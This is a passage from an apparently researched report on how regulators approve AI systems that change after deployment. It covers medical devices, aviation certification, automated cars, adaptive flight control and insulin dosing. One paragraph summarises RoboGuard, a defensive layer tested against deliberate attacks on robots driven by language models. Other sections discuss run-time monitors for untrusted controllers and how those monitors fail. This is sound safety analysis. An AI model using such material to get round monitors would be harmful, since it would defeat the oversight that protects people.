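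According to Hall Render, a master file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results on health benchmarks and for subgroups of patients, safety guardrails, and commitments about updates. If thirty products use the same model, the developer could explain it once, and reviewers would be less likely to reach different views of it. Innolitics says FDA staff had already suggested a master file in 2024, in the minutes of a meeting about a device built on someone else's model.

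The FDA's question 25 mentions a model developer's "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are likely to be a small part of a general-model developer's business, while details of the model's training are among its most valuable secrets. A file that lists known failures could also hurt the developer in a lawsuit. Innolitics replies that openness could help a developer win customers, because device makers would prefer a model that is easier to get through review. That may be true for developers competing for hospital business, but it is less convincing for one whose model every device maker already wants.

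Even with better incentives, the FDA would learn about the model from the file, but the device maker might not. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that a file would not authorize the model for any use, and that the maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. The maker would therefore remain responsible for the model even if only the supplier and the FDA had read the file.

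The capsule comparison also weakens once the product is on sale. A drug company can keep a batch of capsules in a warehouse and test it, whereas a model on another company's computers can change between two requests. US drug regulations (21 CFR 314.420) partly address this by requiring the holder of a master file to notify every company that relies on it before making a change. The same duty would probably help makers of AI devices more than any amount of detail about architecture. A voluntary file with a firm commitment to give notice and keep old versions running for a stated time would be worth having even if it contained little else.

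### What the commenters want

The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them.

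This is partly persuasive, since a clinic can't test a model it has never seen. But "developer" could mean the company that trained the model or the one that sells the product, and they are well equipped to evaluate different things. The first knows what changed in the model last week and the second knows what the product is supposed to do, but neither knows that the clinic left an old protocol in the document store.

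Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, though in her experience "that's not always happening". She said hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. In the same article, Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report how their products are changing. For products built on another company's model, that reporting would depend on the supplier's willingness to disclose changes to the model.

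Industry groups are more worried about new rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, asks the FDA to judge a device on its specific intended tasks and to identify where it is and isn't reliable. Testing each task separately would help when a supplier changes its model, because the device maker could see which tasks the device now performs worse. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wants the FDA to check first whether existing rules already cover these devices, and to avoid restrictive requirements where they don't.

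*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency's pathways needed updating. AdvaMed's view is reasonable for products whose makers control every part. The case for updating the rules is much stronger when a change to the product begins at a company that has never applied to the FDA.

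### Agents that change themselves

An agent that stores memories or writes its own tools can also change without any of the three companies changing it. Zhu and colleagues describe a medical agent as having six parts: perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tools and reflection on its own actions. They argue that an agent's competence depends more on how well these parts work together than on the model's parameter count, and that connecting the agent to a new archive or specialist program often helps more than retraining. If so, the model's version number leaves out much of what determines how the agent behaves.

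One paper calls an agent that improves itself through experience "an aspirational frontier rather than a solved capability" and says that no current medical system is fully autonomous. But an agent doesn't need to be very advanced to change itself. It might write a short program to convert children's drug doses from one unit to another, save it and reuse it for months. If the program rounds badly for very small babies, the agent will repeat the mistake every time, and the mistake won't appear in any release notes.

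Suppose fifty hospitals install version 2.1 of an agent, and each copy keeps its own notes. Six months later the copies all still display "2.1", but they are now fifty different systems, each shaped by the habits of the local staff. A fault that one hospital finds may not exist at the other forty-nine, and an agent that passes a test at one hospital could still fail it at another.

Evidence also goes out of date faster. If an agent handles many cases without a serious error but keeps revising its memory along the way, the result reflects the average performance of all its versions, and the current version may be worse. Counting only the cases since the last revision may leave too few to show much.

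It makes more sense to treat such an agent's notes as part of the product than as input, which means that the agent is learning continually even though its parameters are locked and nobody has retrained anything. One could argue that its memory is just another input, like a patient's record, and that the agent is locked because the same input still gives the same result, apart from the usual randomness. But a patient's record describes the patient, whereas the notes describe how the agent should act.

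The system can also repeat the retrained sepsis model's mistake without any change to its parameters, by saving a note that the patients it warns about rarely get sepsis.

Mirto and colleagues argue that evidence about agents needs refreshing after deployment, because the agents' behavior can drift with memory, updates and changing workflows. As a useful first step, a log like MedLog could record the version number, the safety filter, the prompt, and the state of the agent's memory and tools for every answer. Investigators could then reconstruct the system that made a particular mistake, provided the developer still runs that model.

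The maker can also limit what the agent keeps. It could erase the notes after each patient, which would remove the problem but also most of the benefit. Or the agent could propose changes to its memory and tools, and the maker could collect them, test them together and release them once a month under a new version number. The agent would learn more slowly, but each month's tests would apply to the system that hospitals were using.

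## Aircraft and road vehicles: approving one version at a time

Aviation already handles software changes in batches, each with its own part number. Machine learning software is difficult to approve even the first time, because much of the usual evidence that flight software is correct means little for a model that learned its behavior from data.

### Why full coverage proves little

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the maker must write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test the result. Engineers then measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code the tests ran. Suppose a program contains the rule "if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up, sound the horn", but every test took place above 500 feet. The coverage report shows that the horn instruction never ran. The engineers then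 either add a test or find that the instruction has no known purpose.

A neural network has no such rules to miss. Whatever the input, the program runs every neuron, and each one multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and passes the result on. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make the output useless, but coverage would still be 100%. Tracing fails too, because no engineer can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

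A finer measure doesn't solve the problem. In many networks a neuron outputs zero unless its sum is positive, so testers could count the patterns of neurons that switch on. But 50 such neurons allow up to 2^50 patterns, about a million billion. Although many of them can never occur, the rest are usually still too many to test. Reaching a pattern also doesn't show that the network's answer was right.

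A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated range, which testing can't do. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex, the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks. Researchers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. However, someone first has to state each property precisely. This can be done for "if the other aircraft is far away and slower, don't order a sharp turn", but nobody knows how to define as precisely what a runway looks like to a camera. A proof also applies only to one set of weights, so the maker has to run it again after retraining.

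### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responds to this problem with *learning assurance*. The maker must show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and still works on new and disturbed inputs. This approach shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data.

A company making a camera system that helps a pilot line up with a runway starts by defining the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system should work, such as daylight, paved runways and visibility above five kilometers. It then collects images that represent those conditions and keeps the training and test images separate.

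EASA also wants evidence that the domain has no untested gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the agency suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking how much data each contains. Five conditions, each cut into ten ranges, produce 100,000 boxes, and ten conditions produce ten billion. Checking one image from each of the ten billion boxes, at one image a second, would take about 317 years. Makers therefore need to justify treating many boxes alike.

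Another objective asks for a limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs than it did in testing. A simple version, for n independent test images that played no part in building the model, holds with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 images the last term is about 0.012, so a model that got 1% of the test images wrong has a true error rate of at most about 2.2%. This guarantee holds only if the images seen in flight resemble the test images, and 2.2% is far above the failure rates acceptable for aircraft.

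The maker trains the model offline, on the ground, and the aircraft carries only the finished version. That version is under *configuration control*, which means the maker can show exactly which data, settings and tools produced it. The maker must also show that moving the model to the aircraft's computer hasn't degraded it. A network trained with precise numbers may run on board with rounded ones. If it scores two options at 0.512 and 0.509, rounding could change the scores to 0.508 and 0.511 and reverse the choice.

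For the same reason, approval doesn't automatically carry over when the maker changes the computer or the development tools. Even if the weights haven't changed, the maker has to analyze the impact of the change and work out which objectives to demonstrate again.

EASA initially decided to accept machine learning only in the less critical software, and only where the maker trained it offline on labeled examples. The table shows how that limit lines up with the coverage that DO-178C demands:

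| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required | Machine learning accepted at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | Every decision, and each condition's separate effect on it | No |
| B | Hazardous, such as fatal injuries to a few people | Every decision, both ways | No |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | Every statement | Yes |
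| D | Minor | None | Yes |

The exclusion covers the levels where coverage matters most, so it mostly postpones the coverage problem rather than solving it. Postponing it seems right for now, because testing can't demonstrate the reliability that level A needs, and nobody has yet agreed on what other evidence would be enough for a learned model. A maker also can't get around the limit by putting a network inside a larger system because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, the network must meet the full rigor of the level assigned to it.

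### Online learning and language models

In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this guidance into detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers should retrain offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented changes, while operators watch for declining performance.

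The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* lists the proposal's main exclusions, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that learn online. If that summary is exact, the limit on criticality is less strict than the earlier one, which also excluded machine learning from level B. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal leaves generative AI to a later extension.

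EASA's second concept paper, from March 2024, left language models for later. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed third edition, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI, and advanced automation with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the proposal's opening chapters, reports that language models are now in scope and that makers would be able to use off-the-shelf ones, within strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation.

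This is hard to reconcile with learning assurance, because an avionics company that buys a general language model usually can't show what data went into it, let alone that the data represent the operational domain. Approval would have to rest mostly on the limit on criticality, rather than on evidence about training as it does elsewhere. Configuration control would probably also require the company to hold its own fixed copy of the model.

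Neither document is binding. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period on the November proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration makes much the same distinction in different terms. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency calls locked models *learned* AI and continually learning ones *learning* AI. It says developers can assure the safety of learned AI during design and validation, in a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. Learning AI systems may adapt in ways that end up "weakening their original safety profile", according to a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The agency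 will approve fixed models first.

The two agencies differ more in method. EASA writes a framework before it considers products, while the FAA starts with a product and works out with the maker how existing rules could apply. The FAA records the result in an *issue paper*.

Collins Aerospace, which makes avionics, deliberately chose a modest product to take through this process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for a flight. The usual method needs heavy computation, and Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is at level D.

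Collins first sent the FAA a white paper describing the network's design, its intended operating conditions, the training data and how the company had collected and prepared them, and the tools and settings it used for training. Test results showed that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording that *means of compliance*. It applies to the network under several technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for equipment such as terrain warning units.

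The case shows that a neural network can be approved under the existing system, which not everyone had expected. But it is about as easy as such a case could be. Level D requires no structural coverage, so Collins didn't have to find a substitute for it. The network replaces an existing calculation, so Collins could presumably run that calculation to get the right answer for any test flight. No such calculation exists for a network that spots runways or other aircraft. A poor suggestion also mostly wastes fuel, provided that the pilot notices any with worse consequences. But EASA (2026) warns in a paper for aviation authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough alone, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

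European and American standards bodies are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that could spare manufacturers from proving compliance separately in Europe and the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first edition in mid-2026. It covers systems only up to level C and, according to The Air Current, only frozen models trained on labeled examples. The FAA worries that the standard focuses too much on how companies develop a model and too little on the model they install. The agency wants figures for the installed model's expected error, the confidence in that estimate, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

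The FAA's argument is stronger for a model with many versions. Good data collection makes the next version more likely to be good, but it doesn't show that a particular retraining worked. Process evidence is still useful for explaining failures and judging whether the tests cover the right conditions.

### Cars that change overnight

A carmaker can replace the software in hundreds of thousands of vehicles in a few days. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, usually under United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, governs later changes to the software. The European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024.

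Under the regulation, an authority first audits the maker's *software update management system* and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker has to record which vehicles will receive it, their software versions before and after, and whether the new software works with the rest of the vehicle. The maker must also determine whether the update affects anything an authority approved.

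The next step depends on the answer to that last question. A new music player needs no further approval, but a maker that changes the approved behavior of the steering must go back to the authority to extend the approval or get a new one. Identification numbers tied to particular regulations let an inspector check which approved software a car is running. If an over-the-air installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

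Regulation 156 barely addresses how well the new software drives. Other regulations set performance tests for particular functions, but no short list of tests can cover everything an automated car will meet in a city. Developers therefore also write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

Suppose one claim is that the car stays stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing. Supporting claims might be that the cameras detect the lights, that the planning software treats them as a signal to stop, and that the car still behaves safely when a tree hides them. When the developer retrains the camera model, engineers find which claims relied on evidence from the old one, mark that evidence as out of date, rerun the tests and look for new hazards. For example, the retrained model might mistake a parked bus's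 hazard lights for a stop signal, causing the car to block a junction. The engineers can keep the evidence about the brakes unless the new model makes the car brake harder or more often.

A safety case makes it possible to approve a release without repeating every test, but it depends on engineers correctly tracing what the change affects. If they miss a claim that relied on the old model, the old evidence stays in the file and still appears valid. Researchers are trying similar arguments in aviation. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues use one to look for safety risks in an AI system that aligns aircraft with the runway.

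The UN is extending this approach to automated driving in general. Regulation 157, the existing rule, covers only systems that keep a car in its lane under limited conditions. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft covering automated driving systems more broadly and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the company, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring in service. Even if the vote passed in June, the draft could not come into force before about January 2027, so Regulation 157 still applies as of December 2026.

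### A recall that no car had to visit a garage for

The United States does not require government approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must recall them if they find a safety defect. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can also investigate and order a recall.

In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around a bus. Waymo said the bus had been partly blocking a driveway and the taxi had approached from an angle where it couldn't see the lights or the sign. In Austin, the school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year.

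The remedy was new software, which Waymo had installed across the fleet by November 17, weeks before the recall. The company said the cars now handled buses much better. But the school district said five violations had occurred after Waymo told it about earlier software changes meant to solve the problem. More violations followed the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

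Showing that such a fix works can take hundreds of trials. Suppose the old software failed at one stopped bus in 200. By the rule of three, the new software would have to handle about 600 stopped buses without a failure before the developer could be 95% confident that its failure rate was lower. The developer can stage many of these encounters on a closed track or in simulation, but it has to think of the awkward angles first. Collecting them on public roads would put children at risk if the fix didn't work.

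### What fixed versions cost

Waymo could send out its fix within weeks of the first reports because no authority had to approve it. If the company had needed approval and waited nine months, as IDx-DR's maker did, its cars would have kept encountering school buses while running the old software for most of another school year.

A rough calculation can help decide whether a fix should wait for approval. If a known fault causes two incidents a month and approval takes six months, waiting allows 12 incidents. Suppose that releasing the fix immediately carries a 5% chance of introducing a new fault, which would cause 20 incidents a month and take a month to remove. The expected number of incidents from a new fault is then 0.05 × 20 = 1. Immediate release therefore results in far fewer expected incidents if the fix works, but Austin's experience shows that a regulator shouldn't assume it will.

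The answer changes if the new fault could destroy an airliner, because one crash would outweigh many minor failures. It also changes if people can avoid the known fault while they wait for a fix. A crew, for example, can ignore or switch off a cruise-level adviser and lose only a little fuel. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools when children were arriving and leaving, and said the company refused. Restricting where or when a system operates needs no new model, so regulators can demand it at once, even if a permanent fix takes months to approve.

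Fixed versions can also make problems faster to correct. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 suddenly lost altitude and several people on board were hurt. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer running a recent software version. At the end of November it warned that about 6,000 aircraft might need work, and EASA ordered airlines to fix affected aircraft before their next normal flight. Most only had to go back to the previous version, which took a few hours each, and airlines had dealt with nearly all of them within days. They could do this quickly because an approved earlier version existed and they knew which aircraft had the new one. This was conventional software with no learned components. If each aircraft had been adjusting its own software, airlines might have had no common version to go back to.

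The benefits lost when systems never get approved are harder to see. The third EASA concept paper would start to count them. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. The idea is sensible, but the evidence will be hard to get, because a system has to fly before anyone can measure how many accidents it prevents. The paper suggests "shadow operations", but these can't show how a tired crew would have responded, and shadow deployment in a hospital has the same limit.

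Approving only fixed versions also excludes systems that are useful because they change during use. An adaptive flight controller, for example, might retune itself within seconds of damage to a wing, too quickly for anyone to approve a new version.

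## Keeping an adapting system within limits while it runs

In the 1950s, engineers began building flight controllers that retune themselves. Their designers have to either show beforehand that the retuning will work or limit the damage if it doesn't.

### How a controller adapts

If an aircraft's nose is rising two degrees a second faster than the pilot wants, an ordinary controller measures this error and moves the tail surfaces to push the nose down. The *gain* is how far it moves them for each degree per second of error. The surfaces have less effect in thin air, so a gain that works at low altitude may be too low higher up. An adaptive controller changes its own gain during the flight to keep the error small. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces adaptive control to early autopilots and a method called the MIT rule, whose main idea all later methods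 share.

In a very simple case, let e be the error and k the gain. The controller pushes against the error with strength k × e, so that

rate of change of e = a × e − k × e

Here a describes how fast the error would grow without any control. The designer doesn't know a, but any k larger than a will make the error die away. The controller therefore raises k for as long as there is an error:

rate of change of k = γ × e²

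where γ sets the speed of adaptation. To prove that this works, engineers construct a quantity that behaves like stored energy:

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

with k* = a + 1, a gain that would be high enough. Putting the two rules into V shows that it changes at a rate of exactly −e². V can't drop below zero, but it keeps falling while any error remains, so the error has to die away. Nobody ever needs to find out what a is.

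The proof assumes that the first equation is exactly right, with a constant a, a push that takes effect at once, and a perfect sensor. With a noisy sensor, the measured error never settles at zero, so the gain k keeps rising. This would be harmless if the equation were exactly right, because every gain above a works. But real control surfaces take time to move. If the gain is too high, the controller is still pushing the nose down after it has come level, then overcorrects the other way, and the swings grow.

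In the 1980s Rohrs and colleagues showed that an adaptive controller can lose control of a system despite having a stability proof. Their simulated system was nearly the same as the designer's simple model, but it included a fast-reacting part that the model left out. Any feedback gain was stable in the model, but a gain above about 17 made the full system unstable. A steady oscillation at the wrong frequency made the controller raise its gain past that point, and the system went out of control.

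*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the models behind adaptive controllers are approximations that may hold only near one operating condition. Once designers allow for what the model leaves out, the guarantees usually cover only a limited range. Common fixes are to stop adapting when the error is small enough to be noise, and to cap the gain. A cap works well, but setting it requires knowing the highest safe gain.

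### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how the MH-96 kept its gains as high as it could. It checked its own output for oscillations of about half a cycle per second, lowered the gains when the oscillations grew too large and otherwise raised them. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry.

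On November 15, 1967, the X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a later NASA re-examination by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence. Starting a minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The aircraft drifted sideways, went into a spin, and came out of it upside down in a steep dive. The MH-96 adaptive control system then began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, 26 degrees a second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

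Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation, but they don't blame the MH-96 controller alone. Managers had not required anyone to test the experiment's equipment for flight conditions. Ground controllers kept telling Adams he looked good after he reported two malfunction lights. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. The procedure required Adams to switch it off when he took manual control, and the evidence indicates that he forgot. Switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

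Dydek and colleagues emphasize the adaptation method more. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and reproduced most of the accident, though not Adams's recovery from the spin. With a modern adaptive controller that allows for the limits of the control surfaces, the simulated aircraft survived the same fault. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulation can't show that much, because they chose the fault and knew about it when they designed the new controller. A better adaptation rule also would not have repaired Adams's instruments or made ground control abort the flight.

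*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That is only mildly reassuring, because few crewed vehicles have had such control. Even so, the adaptive controller for NASA's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's design, according to the agency's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

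### Neural networks on an F-15

In 2006 NASA let a neural network learn in flight on a modified F-15 fighter. The network compared the aircraft's response with a reference model's and reduced the difference "without regard to knowing the cause" (*The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*). This is useful after damage, when there may be no time to diagnose it.

*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes one set of flights in which the control system imitated a frozen stabilator, one of the movable tail surfaces. Adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but pilots tended to set off oscillations in roll.

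Most of the safeguards were outside the network. NASA planned to try the software on a ground test bench first, then fly it only within a limited range of conditions. Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the network ran on a separate research processor. Because the failures were simulated, the pilots could return to flying an undamaged aircraft by ending the experiment, which the crew of a damaged airliner could not do.

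Adaptation can also keep an aircraft flying. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) reports a NASA test in which the controller started with a model of a stable vehicle, although the real vehicle was unstable. The controller quickly detected the instability and changed its gain, and an adaptive correction kept the vehicle stable.

### A monitor and a backup

Switching off the MH-96 depended on a pilot who was already struggling with several other failures. *Run-time assurance* makes that switch automatic. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, has four parts:

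- an untrusted controller, which does the driving or flying and may be a neural network that is still learning;
- a simple backup controller, which engineers have verified;
- a monitor, which checks how close the system is to danger;
- a switching rule, which hands control to the backup while it can still keep the system safe.

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. The backup can brake at 5 m/s², but it takes half a second to act. The distance it needs is

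speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 400 / 10 = 50 meters

The backup must therefore take over while at least 50 meters remain. At 49 meters it's too late, however well the backup brakes.

This arrangement makes retraining much easier to approve. The argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so its maker could replace it overnight, or let it learn on the road, and the car would still stop in time. But engineers have to verify everything the calculation relies on, including the software that does the switching, and small changes in the assumptions matter:

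| Assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 50 m |
| The monitor checks only every 0.2 seconds | 54 m |
| The untrusted controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 54 m |
| A wet road halves the braking | 90 m |

A large margin can make a monitor brake when it doesn't need to. At 20 meters per second, drivers who keep a two-second gap are 40 meters behind the car in front, so a monitor that treated that car as a stationary obstacle would brake constantly in ordinary traffic. A 10-meter gap guarantees safety if the car in front is moving at the same speed and can't brake harder than the car behind, but not if it hits a parked truck and stops dead.

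The scheme depends on accurate measurements. If the sensor reads 10 meters too far, the backup takes over at a reading of 50 meters, when the obstacle is only 40 meters away. The car travels 10 meters during the delay and brakes over the remaining 30, so it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. If the vision software mistakes the truck for an overhead sign, the monitor has no obstacle to measure and the backup never takes over. A separate radar may help if it doesn't have the same blind spot. If the monitor gets its distances from the same network that steers the car, one mistake can make both fail.

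Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why many rules of the road are hard to enforce with a monitor. Braking for a bus is easy, but the monitor first has to detect that the bus has stopped with its lights flashing, which requires learned vision software.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a safety layer for robots that use a language model to turn ordinary-language instructions into plans. A second language model, shielded from the user's instructions, turns general safety rules into precise conditions about the objects on the robot's map. Conventional software then corrects any plan that breaks those conditions. In tests with deliberate attacks, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

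That is a large improvement, but it's a measured rate, not a proof like the one for braking. The conventional software can guarantee that a plan meets the conditions, but not that the second model wrote the right conditions or that the map shows everyone in the room.

### Insulin pumps, and why diagnosis is different

Automated insulin delivery is the closest medical parallel to the braking example. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm decides how much insulin the pump should give, and the software limits the dose. The user can also make the system more cautious. The FDA's summary of the SmartAdjust algorithm, for example, describes an "Activity" setting for exercise that reduces insulin by raising the glucose target to 150 mg/dL for up to 24 hours.

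The fallback is to stop the insulin, but insulin already in the body keeps working for hours. If a user has 1.5 units still active and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, glucose will fall another 60 mg/dL unless the user eats. To keep it from going below 70, the pump has to stop while glucose is still at least 130. If the sensor reads 20% too high, a reading of 130 means a real level of about 108, and glucose will fall to about 48, which is dangerously low.

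Stopping insulin delivery isn't safe for long either, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin. The backup therefore has to restart delivery at a safe rate or get the user to act.

Developers now want these systems to require less input from users. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a trial of a new algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. Early results suggest that it may keep glucose on target even when users don't announce their meals. Doing without meal announcements removes one source of human error but makes the algorithm more dependent on the sensor.

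Makers can test in advance how a system handles sensor error. Innolitics' *Dexcom Smart Basal* describes software that recommends doses of long-acting insulin for people with type 2 diabetes. Its maker tested the software in simulation with biased glucose readings. Clinicians also reviewed 401 recommendations and accepted 96.5% without changes. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the doses were good or the clinicians had got used to agreeing.

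Diagnosis lacks most of what makes this work:

| | Braking car | Insulin pump | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a monitor can measure | Distance and speed | Glucose | Nothing that quickly shows whether the answer is right |
| Limit it can enforce | Stopping distance | Dose and predicted glucose | None that suits every patient |
| Fallback | Brake | Reduce or stop insulin for a while | A clinician, if one is free |
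| When a mistake shows | Within seconds | Within hours | Often after days or weeks |

Withholding an answer can harm patients, because someone having a stroke can't safely wait for a second opinion. Sending every doubtful case to the emergency room also does harm. Hospitals can still monitor diagnostic software statistically over many cases, but this can't protect the patient currently being diagnosed.

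Some limits do transfer. The clinic's message-sorting software could mark a patient's message "urgent" whenever it can't interpret the language model's answer. A hospital could prevent an agent from ordering a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy. Such rules stop specific harmful actions, but they don't stop a wrong diagnosis that breaks none of them.

### What did the FDA clear for UpDoc?

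UpDoc (2026) announced in June that its insulin software for adults with type 2 diabetes was the first FDA-cleared medical device software "that uses patient-facing large language models". This seems to conflict with the government's statement that the FDA has authorized no generative device. MedTech Dive also reported in September that no device on the market used the technology "in a regulated way".

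The FDA's record (K253281) confirms much of the company's account. The FDA (2025) sent its clearance letter on December 23, 2025. Patients can type, chat or speak to an "UpDoc Agent" to report their glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin doses. A clinician chooses the insulin, the glucose target, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting it, and the software calculates each new dose from those settings. By default, no adjustment can exceed 20%. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

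But none of the letter, its attached summary, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) noted in June that it wasn't yet clear whether the company's announcement referred to this clearance or a newer one. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, connects the announcement to the December letter, and that seems the more likely reading.

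If so, both statements could be true, because the FDA may count a device as generative only when the model produces the medical output, which here is the dose. Or the company may have added the language model in a way the public summaries don't describe. The record shows a conversational interface around a fixed dosing protocol, but not what kind of software runs the conversation.

The design is sensible either way, because the part that talks to the patient can't invent a dose. It can still pass on a wrong fact, which Innolitics identifies as the main risk. Suppose a patient taking 30 units says her morning glucose was 70, and the software records 170. The protocol may then raise a dose that it should have lowered. Because the 20% limit applies to each increase and not to the total, four increases in a row would take her from 30 units to 62. With some insulins, the clinician can allow an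 increase every three days. The clinician's maximum dose would stop the increases if it is low enough.

The symptom lock also depends on the conversation. If the patient says she has been "a bit shaky" and the software records no symptoms, the lock never engages. A glucose meter that sends its readings directly to the software avoids errors in recording them, but it can't detect shakiness. Reading each entry back to the patient would catch some errors in both readings and symptoms.

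UpDoc performed no clinical testing for this clearance. It submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, and the FDA judged the product equivalent to an older dose calculator. The public summaries give no error rate for turning speech into data. An earlier randomized trial at Stanford found that a voice assistant improved patients' insulin adherence and shortened the time to the right dose, according to DHInsights. But that trial ended in 2022, and its results may not apply to the language models UpDoc later adopted.

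The clearance includes a change control plan that lets the company add insulin products, languages, dosing features and ways of entering data, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan doesn't list a new version of a language model as a permitted change. Such an update would leave the dosing logic untouched, so a test of that logic alone would pass even if the new model made more errors in capturing what patients said. The company would also need to replay recorded conversations through the whole product and count the errors in the facts it captures, especially missed symptoms.

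The protocol can constrain the conversation only while the product's job stays this narrow. According to Innolitics, the FDA's 2026 discussion paper already places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on its risk grid. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. If that system has to diagnose patients as well as set insulin doses, a dose limit will cover only part of what it does.

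## Who monitors after approval, and whether monitoring can replace testing

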